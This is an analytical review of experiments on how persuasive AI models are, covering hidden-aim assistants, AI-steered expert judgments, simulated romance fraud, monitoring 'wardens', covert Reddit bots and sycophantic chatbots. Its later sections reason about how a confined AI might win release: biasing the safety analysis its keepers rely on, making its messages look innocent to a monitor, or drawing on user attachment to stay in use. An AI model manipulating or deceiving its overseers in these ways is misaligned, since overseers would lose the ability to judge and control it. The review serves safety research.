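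The donations are better evidence about behaviour than a rating, because listeners gave up real money. But the sums were tiny, the listeners had only just received the money, and few people object to helping children. Canvassers are also used to meeting donors in person, where a smile or an awkward silence can help them, so a typed chat kept them from using some of their skills.

### Five to ten months later

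In September 2026 the researchers invited the listeners back, about ten months after a typical conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after one in the third. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Listeners from the donation experiment received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

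The 2025 experiments included an earlier check. After one month, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. If listeners had gone on losing 60 per cent of the remaining effect every month, practically nothing would have been left after ten:

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change in opinion disappears within weeks while a small part lasts much longer.

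How much this fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign would need to reach voters shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them. A charity needs only one donation, and a confined AI needs a person to agree only once. The experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations with the same AI would sustain or increase the effect.

### Why other studies found a tie

By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, published in December 2025) found no significant average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people across seven studies with 17,422 participants. The difference, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of scores, so that researchers can combine studies that use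 different scales.

Suppose that ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. Then:

average difference = 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 points

upper end of the interval = 0.09 × 25 ≈ 2.3 points

The AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters is about twice that upper limit, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The review covered older models. Its search ended in May 2025, five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Weak human opponents can't explain the tie, because they would have made it easier for AI to win. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the seven studies, compared messages from these early GPT models with messages by ordinary people and found them about equally persuasive.

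The format also differed. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, which gives a fast writer no advantage because the reader sees one short text from each source and never learns that the person needed an hour to write theirs. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But a good enough model can still be more persuasive than a person with single messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of party styles, GPT-4 matched messages by professional political consultants on some issues and beat them on others.

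Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by analysing five factors together. Conversations favoured AI more than single messages did, but GPT-3 also did better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They had only twelve results, and they warn that the analysis may have found patterns in noise. About three quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies, so the average of zero combines cases where AI did better with cases where it did worse.

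A debate experiment also ended close to a tie. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from 2024, in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had written what. The AI won 51.2 per cent of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. With only 100 debates, its true win rate could plausibly be ten percentage points higher or lower.

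The judges in that experiment read both sides, whereas the listeners in the policy chats heard only one. A human opponent can point out that a statistic is doubtful or irrelevant, so making many claims is less effective. The judges were also deciding who had debated better, not whether they had changed their own minds. They rated the AI higher than people for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and convincingness.

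The difference may come from the AI having an opponent, or from the model being older and weaker than those in the policy chats. If it comes from the opponent, hearing the other side would be a simple defence against a persuasive AI. Running the same debates with a newer model would show how much each factor contributes.

### Listeners with little to lose

The listeners in the 2026 experiments had signed up for paid online studies, and many took part several times. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but people who would never agree to such a chat may respond differently. It is also unclear whether people would spend 14 minutes reading long political arguments without being paid, so such effects may not appear in public life.

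The participants were all talking to strangers, so the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders they already trust. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who may be better than debaters at getting someone to agree to something.

Above all, no listener had resolved beforehand to resist persuasion. Listeners lost nothing by changing a rating, and in the donation experiment they could lose at most £1. They had no duty to hold their position and no warning that the other party might be dangerous. The estimated shift for an AI built for maximum persuasion and a listener who disagrees is 26.5 points, so someone who starts at 5 on the scale would end at 31.5 and still disagree. A few people may have moved much further than the average, but the experiments can't show whether any of them would have moved at all after promising not to.

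## Experiments on acts against the listener's own interest

A gatekeeper who gives in does something they had good reason not to do, unlike someone who gives part of a £1 bonus to charity. Researchers have come somewhat closer to the gatekeeper's case by having AIs steer people into wrong answers, bad purchases and unwise favours. The possible losses were small or imaginary, so each result depends on what the listeners thought they were risking.

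### Quiz takers who lost money by listening

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers and concerned trivia, an illusion or a future event. A control group of 180 worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

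| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None (control group) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 per cent of the time. That overstates Claude's influence, because people working alone got about 30 per cent of the questions wrong anyway. A fairer measure is the share of correct answers that Claude talked people out of:

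share lost = (70.2 − 55.1) ÷ 70.2 ≈ 22 per cent

Claude therefore reduced quiz takers' correct answers by roughly a fifth, and human persuaders reduced them by about a ninth. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75.3 to 57.8 per cent, so the effect isn't limited to Claude.

These people unknowingly gave up real money. They chose the wrong answer because they had come to think it was right, much as an employee types a password into a fake page. They could lose only part of a quiz bonus, and they weren't allowed to search the web, which a careful person would do first.

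Liu and colleagues gave participants a mild warning that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Some quiz takers remained at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. The rate at which they followed Claude's advice then fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. People who stayed equally confident against a human persuader kept following that person's advice about as often as before. This was an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that an AI can lose a listener's trust quickly. If so, a confined AI with one gatekeeper couldn't tell many detectable falsehoods without losing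 that trust, though this protects only listeners who already know enough to detect them.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". Its greater use of these words statistically accounted for part of its lead, but Liu and colleagues warn that the words may only be a sign of something else in Claude's style.

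### An assistant with a hidden aim

People usually consult an assistant for help with a decision, and have no reason to expect an argument. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the assistant secretly tries to steer them toward a bad choice. The 233 participants made either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The bad fitness trackers, for example, included a suspiciously cheap one that might not exist and one with a low price but an expensive subscription.

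Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant had instructions to help. A second had secret instructions to push one of the harmful options. It was told it would score an imaginary 100 points if the person chose that option, 50 if they chose another harmful one, and 0 if they chose the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three received the participant's personality scores.

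| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the financial decisions, 62.3 per cent for the hidden aim and 35.8 per cent for the helpful assistant. The hidden aim therefore added 33 or 26.5 percentage points, depending on the figures used, a large effect either way. Even the helpful assistant left more than a quarter of financial decisions worse than before.

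The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, presumably because GPT-4o had already learned such tactics from human writing. The list may have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. Among people making financial decisions, 29 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted when the assistant had the list, compared with 13 per cent when it had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still described the assistant as helpful.

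The ethical precautions removed most of what might have made people resist. The purchases and quarrels were imaginary, and participants chose for a made-up user with fixed needs. The products had no names, so nobody could look them up or prefer a familiar brand. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, some of whom a real manipulator might have sought out, and explained the best choices to everyone afterwards. A person with no money at stake and no other source of information may as well trust a plausible adviser. The results are therefore better evidence of how far people rely on such an adviser than of how much reluctance it can overcome.

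### Fifty experts and a coin toss

Expertise might help people resist persuasion, since experts have their own information and are paid to use their own judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the same experiment, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what.

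Each specialist used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data from a fictional farm cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advice service had raised farms' productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four technical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, and each had two defensible answers. A coin toss determined which answer the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, adds that the agent's hidden instructions were to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

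The specialists chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, and a coin toss alone would have matched them 50 per cent of the time. Put another way, they chose a given option in about 86 per cent of cases when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent when it favoured the other:

effect of the agent's preference = 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points

Participants who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, neither research experience nor education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

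When the specialists later explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. They could recall most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't simply confused.

Nobody in this experiment acted against their own interest, because both answers to each question were reasonable and the cooperative didn't exist. Agreeing with the agent may have been sensible. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55 per cent of the analyses people did without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it. A busy specialist who finds the agent right about the code has some reason to accept its view on a close call. But clients pay specialists for independent judgment, and here they would mostly have received the result of a coin toss.

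Fifty people is a small sample, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect of 72 points is too large for either fact to explain. The agent's influence on the final recommendation is much less certain. A separate coin toss decided which recommendation the agent would favour, and the specialist was only 17 points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, a difference that could be due to chance.

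Yet the agent's four technical preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was also exploratory. If the result holds up, an adviser can largely determine a decision without arguing for it, by influencing the smaller choices it depends on.

### A week of friendly messages

None of these conversations lasted long enough for a friendship to develop. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated romance fraud of the kind that ends in a false investment. Prada (2026) summarised the experiment for Vice that August in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*.

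The 22 participants, mostly from a university community, thought they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each texted two strangers on WhatsApp, chatting with each stranger for at least 15 minutes a day. One stranger was a person with six hours of training in fraudsters' methods. The other was an AI that mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had instructions not to reveal what it was. The researchers' software delayed the AI's replies by minutes, broke them into short bursts and added typing errors. It also sent a friendly message after a long silence if the participant seemed open to one.

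On the last day, both partners asked each participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent, or about ten people and four. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. One participant briefly suspected an AI because the replies were so caring, but "once he said he's typing in between his work projects I believed him". After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it.

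With so few people, the strength of the evidence depends on how many agreed to both requests. If the four who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, then six people favoured the AI and none favoured the human. Luck would produce a split that lopsided about 3 per cent of the time:

2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03

If no one agreed to both, the split was ten to four, which luck would produce about 18 per cent of the time.

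The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. No group received the request from a complete stranger, so the results can't show how much a week of friendship added. The human partners, whom Prada calls scammers, were university recruits. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real fraudsters may be more persuasive because they have months of practice and are often under threat of violence.

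Installing an app at the request of someone you met a week ago is risky, and security training warns against it. But these participants had joined a university study and could reasonably assume that nobody in it would harm them. The ethics board allowed the deception about the AI on the condition that participants faced no more risk than in everyday messaging. The researchers therefore kept the conversations platonic, excluded people in severe distress and monitored the messages for signs of it. They couldn't ask for money, the request that matters in real fraud. In the criminal operations they investigated, junior staff build the trust and then hand the victim to senior specialists, who ask for the money.

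### A month of daily conversation

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a longer relationship in which the AI asked for nothing. The researchers, from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford among others, had 2,028 UK adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. They assigned people to these versions at random and had them discuss either personal matters or politics.

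On scales from 0 to 100, people felt 10.3 points better understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones, and 6.0 points sadder when conversations with them ended. In the first session people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Sadness at parting rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. People were therefore growing more attached to the AI even as they enjoyed it less. Four weeks of conversation did not detectably improve their wellbeing.

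In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the institute, described patterns like addiction, in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The changes went in that direction, but an average difference of 6 points in sadness is far from a compulsion, though the average could hide a few people who became very attached. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, so it may partly reflect ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

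The moderately warm versions of the AI had the strongest effect on attachment, and the most eager one put some people off. Letting the AI remember earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, which is a little surprising if one expects an assistant to gain influence by remembering its user.

The change in reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, may be the most useful to a persuader. In the first week, people who talked about personal matters relied on the AI 7.2 points more than those who talked about politics, and by the fourth week the difference was 10.1 points. This gives some support to Barnes's idea that an AI could keep its influence as long as people keep coming back to it. But Kirk and colleagues never had the AI use people's attachment to get anything from them. Gressel and colleagues tested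 a request after a week of friendship, but neither study followed a month of friendship with a request that people had a strong reason to refuse.

### Whether a second AI can protect the listener

In all these experiments the listener faced the AI alone. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave some listeners a "warden", a second AI that reads the conversation as it happens and privately advises the listener when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning, and the listener can ignore its advice.

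The 120 participants each worked through four imaginary decisions with an AI adviser. They chose between two job candidates, decided how much access to their files a coding agent should have, picked a strategy to present to a company's board, and invested in one of three funds. In two of the four decisions, chosen at random, the adviser had a secret aim, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling a fund with a high fee. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and the warden was its less capable predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

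People made the choice the hostile adviser wanted 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The first figure includes people who would have picked the weaker of two candidates anyway, so it doesn't measure persuasion alone. The 35-point drop is more informative because wardens were assigned at random. The warden reduced the adviser's success most with the investment, by 45 points, and least with hiring, by 19 points, though the hiring result could have been due to chance.

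The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user. Some false alarms did little harm, as when people refused access to a folder but offered to upload the files the agent needed.

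Whether such a helper is worth having depends on how common hostile advisers are. If a manipulated decision and a needlessly cautious one are equally costly, the warden breaks even when the share of hostile advisers is:

8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20 per cent

If only one adviser in a hundred is hostile, the warden is justified only when a manipulated decision is at least about 24 times as harmful as an overcautious one. That is easily true when the decision is whether to release a dangerous AI, but probably not when it is which fitness tracker to choose.

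Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AIs played the users. Wardens cut the hostile advisers' success from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent, and even a warden much weaker than the adviser reduced it by an average of 21.2 percentage points. This is encouraging for people guarding an AI that is more capable than any helper they can trust, because noticing a push towards a conclusion may be easier than producing a convincing one. But the advisers' secret aims concerned the users, whereas an AI that expected a warden to read its messages could try to make them look innocent to both the user and the warden.

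### How far this reaches a forewarned gatekeeper

In all of these experiments where the AI had an aim, it was hidden from the listener. A gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game knows the aim from the start. The nearest equivalents are the quiz takers, who knew their partner might be unhelpful but not on which questions, and the people with a warden, who learned of the danger during the conversation. Both groups became harder to steer, though many still made the choice the AI was steering them toward. None of them had decided beforehand to refuse, and the people with a warden still had to choose a fund or a candidate, whereas a gatekeeper can refuse by doing nothing.

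A warning may also protect a person's decisions better than their feelings. "Silicon sycophants", a 30-year-old paper by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, showed that people respond to a machine's flattery even when they know it is flattery, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. A gatekeeper could likewise know exactly what the AI is doing and still grow fond of it. Fondness need not lead the gatekeeper to release the AI, but Kirk and colleagues' results suggest it would make the conversations harder to end.

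The experiment with specialists suggests a less direct danger. The agent's preference had a very large effect on technical choices that seemed minor and a much smaller, uncertain effect on the recommendation itself. People may be more careful with a decision they recognise as important. If so, a confined AI would gain little by pleading for release and more by helping with the safety analysis that its keepers use to decide. A gatekeeper who has vowed to refuse every plea might release the AI because they trusted that analysis, and feel that the judgment was entirely their own. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that agents' preferences could make AI safety reviews less independent.

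Only a direct test could show how often a forewarned person would grant a grave request, and no such test would be ethical. The participant would have to believe that saying yes might cause a catastrophe, and the AI would have to be free to say anything, including threats and appeals to private grief. If the danger were real, running the experiment would be wrong. If it were invented, the people who gave in would believe, at least for a while, that they had done something terrible, as Milgram's volunteers did. Gressel and colleagues' ethics board allowed no more risk than everyday messaging carries, which rules out both versions. Researchers could tell participants that the danger is imaginary, but then they would be repeating the AI-box game. Anyone who knows that a committee has approved the study can also infer that nothing very bad will happen if they say yes, which a real gatekeeper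 can't.

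## What is seen outside the laboratory

Two weeks after the American midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no sign of AI changing minds in elections or on social media. This may be surprising, because any political campaign or intelligence agency can now use models like the ones that beat champion debaters.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost heavily. If the advertisements had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, and one got replies from only 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted.

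Covert propaganda seems to have done no better. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody measured their effect.

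The election results are weaker evidence than they look. An advertisement made with AI is still a one-way message, so it doesn't test the skill that the experiments measured. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls miss for many reasons. The chatbot campaigns were also too small to show up in any result. In a 2026 race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a chatbot texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of one candidate, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Suppose the chatbot won over 5 in every 100 of those who replied:

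10,000 × 0.05 = 500 votes

Those 500 votes are about 0.05 per cent of the people texted. A chatbot twice as persuasive would have won 1,000 votes, and no poll would have detected either effect.

Linch weighed the same conflict in October 2026 and was less categorical than Tadepalli. Linch's best guess, held with moderate uncertainty, was that current AI systems are between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. The experiments suggest the top of that range or higher, but Linch gave more weight to how little influence AI appears to have in the world. The estimate doesn't contradict the laboratory results, because Linch's definition of persuasion covers much more than argument, and an AI could be excellent at arguing in a chat window but poor at most of the rest.

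### A covert test on Reddit

In an experiment from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. Users of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award it a "delta".

Three versions of the AI wrote replies. The generic version used only the post. The personalised version also used guesses about the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the user's earlier posts. The third version was trained on replies that had previously won deltas on the forum.

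Eagleman's *when the bots came to debate* reports that the generic version succeeded 17 per cent of the time and the personalised one 18 per cent, and that nobody on the forum noticed the bots in four months. The researchers' draft put the rate for human users at about 3 per cent. Many human replies are short or careless, so a ranking against individual users is more informative, and Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile. Personalisation added only one percentage point, which fits the laboratory finding that a few facts about a listener help very little.

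Nobody paid these users to read the replies or award deltas, so the study addresses part of Tadepalli's objection. But they had come to the forum to have their views challenged, and more than four in five replies still did not earn a delta.

The AI's accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Such personal stories can persuade people who would have questioned a bare argument. The reported success rates don't separate the effect of the false biographies from that of the reasoning.

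Linch compares the result with a test in which OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written for the same kind of forum. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile there, so Linch suspects that laboratory tests underestimate what AI can do. But the two figures measure different things. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that how persuasive a message seems to raters is rarely related to how well it persuades.

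The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected that users had never agreed to take part. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The researchers had told the models that the users had given informed consent. They argued that the risk of misuse made the subject important to study, and said they had checked each reply for harmful content before posting it.

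Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers agreed not to publish, so other scientists can't check the analysis properly. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI to gain power illegitimately would probably lie too.

### Delusion and attachment

The largest changes of mind reported outside the laboratory happened in long private conversations, apparently without anyone intending them. In August 2025 The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who began by asking ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He sent warnings to security experts and government agencies.

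Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, so he was not simply gullible. It reassured him each time. He broke out of the delusion after he described his discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him the discovery was almost certainly not real. Gemini had taken no part in the previous three weeks of conversation. The maintenance worker who refused the caller's orders in the McDonald's hoax was also new to the situation.

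OpenAI published the best-known estimates of how common such problems are in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time:

possible psychosis or mania: 800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

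heightened attachment: 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people

These figures can't show how many people ChatGPT made ill. The World Health Organization estimates that 0.29 per cent of people have schizophrenia, and many of them presumably use chatbots. A rate of 0.07 per cent could therefore arise even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. It could also include thousands of people who became deluded through their conversations. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and don't use chatbots over time.

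In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used an AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly 1 in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with potential for such distortion more favourably than others. The classifier looked for patterns such as Claude confirming an elaborate conspiracy theory, but it couldn't establish what the user went on to believe.

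Several families have sued AI companies after a relative's suicide. In October 2024, a mother filed a lawsuit in Florida alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into a harmful emotional dependence. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company denied that ChatGPT was responsible. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, including one from Brooks.

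The chat records can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. There is firmer evidence that some models were badly designed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The company admitted that the update had made the model too eager to please, and that it had been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

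When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some users said it felt like losing a friend, which fits the controlled study in which people grew attached to a warm AI over a month. GPT-4o hadn't asked anyone to campaign for it. An AI that wanted to stay in use could likewise benefit from such attachment without persuading its developers of anything.

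### Attention and reach

Tadepalli explains the missing influence mainly by arguing that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have signed up to read long, dense messages, and he thinks their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. A canvasser first has to get people to listen. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

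If they are right, few people should reply to a chatbot that contacts them, and even fewer should stay for a conversation as long as those in the experiments. The available figures fit:

| Attempt | Who replied |
|---|---|
| Social media advertisement offering $1 for a chat (Chen and colleagues) | 73 people sent at least two messages, out of 8,253 who saw it (0.9%) |
| Texts to undecided voters in Wisconsin (Wisconsin Public Radio) | Over 10,000 of more than 1.1 million (about 0.9%) |
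| Texts from one midterm campaign (Tadepalli) | 1.7% |

A firm that sells AI texting to campaigns gave higher figures to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Its partner said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. Even on these figures, only 0.5 to 2 per cent of the people contacted have a long exchange. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, so they have the capacity for far more.

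The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's effect on the public depends on how many people see it as well as how strongly it moves each of them. A mediocre persuader with a huge audience should therefore persuade more people than a brilliant one whom few people hear.

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 10,417 Americans and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, including the cost of finding people to talk to it, compared with $100 for video advertisements. Tadepalli and Simon cite a later study, conducted before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which conversations with an AI changed people's preferences more than typical political advertisements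 do.

The chatbot's advantage depends on an assumption. The videos still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month, but people in an experiment have to watch them carefully. The researchers asked 12 specialists how much of the effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, but to be cautious the researchers used the lowest, which was 1 per cent. At $50 for every thousand viewings:

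with 1 per cent surviving: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per vote

with 14 per cent surviving: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per vote

They made no such reduction for the chatbot, although they noticed that people recruited through social media were less willing to engage with it than participants in the experiments. If the median answer is right, advertisements would be much cheaper than chatbots. Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing their paid offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

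The attention explanation also predicts that AI will have the most influence where people already choose to spend hours talking to it. The cases of delusion fit this, since Brooks went to ChatGPT himself and kept returning. A company that secretly gave a popular assistant a political aim would already have an audience. Weak results from campaign texts are therefore little reassurance about assistants people use every day.

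### Fading, refusals and hidden influence

Opinions changed by an AI also tend to drift back within weeks. Stafford adds in *Language models are persuasive* that someone persuaded in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election, and that whatever led them to their original belief is likely to influence them again. Fading explains why a successful conversation in spring may not matter in autumn. If it were the main reason for the gap, though, conversations just before a vote should have large effects. The Wisconsin chatbot invited questions in the days before the election, so its effect had little time to fade, but about 99 per cent of the people it texted never replied, which fading can't explain.

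Some persuasion may be missing outside the laboratory because models refuse to attempt it. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) instructed models to persuade a user of statements ranging from harmless to plainly criminal, and counted how often each model tried. They had found in August 2025 that many models that refused to help with a crime would still try to persuade someone else to commit it.

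By February 2026 the results differed sharply between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted it nearly every time, compared with 35 per cent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate fell to about 25 per cent when the researchers set it to reason for longer. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash attempted harmful persuasion less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The tests don't cover the models these companies have released since.

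GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were much more willing to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, refusing only 15 to 20 per cent of the time. An AI guarded by a gatekeeper would be arguing for undermining human control. However, the models in these tests were following an instruction, not pursuing an aim of their own.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Several leading models, when permitted to lie, could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. People trusted AI more after it argued for the conspiracy than after it argued against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to make one.

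Model refusals don't explain why AI had so little visible effect on the midterms, since campaign messages are legal and models write them readily. ChatGPT also wrote posts for the covert operations that OpenAI exposed, and those operations still found almost no audience. Refusals may well prevent some attempts to recruit terrorists, however.

AI could also be influencing people in cases that nobody has counted. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes how Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed the use of data while relying heavily on digital advertising and the data firm Cambridge Analytica. Outsiders learned this only later. The most important uses of AI in 2026 may also take time to come to light. The Reddit bots went unnoticed until the researchers revealed them, and the student who caught an AI agent pushing malware in July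 2026 thought it was a human hacker.

Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post after talking with an AI about a conspiracy theory. An AI that had argued against the theory changed what they wrote a great deal, while one that had argued for it had little effect. People may therefore come to believe something false without repeating it where others can see, so influence could also escape notice in this way.

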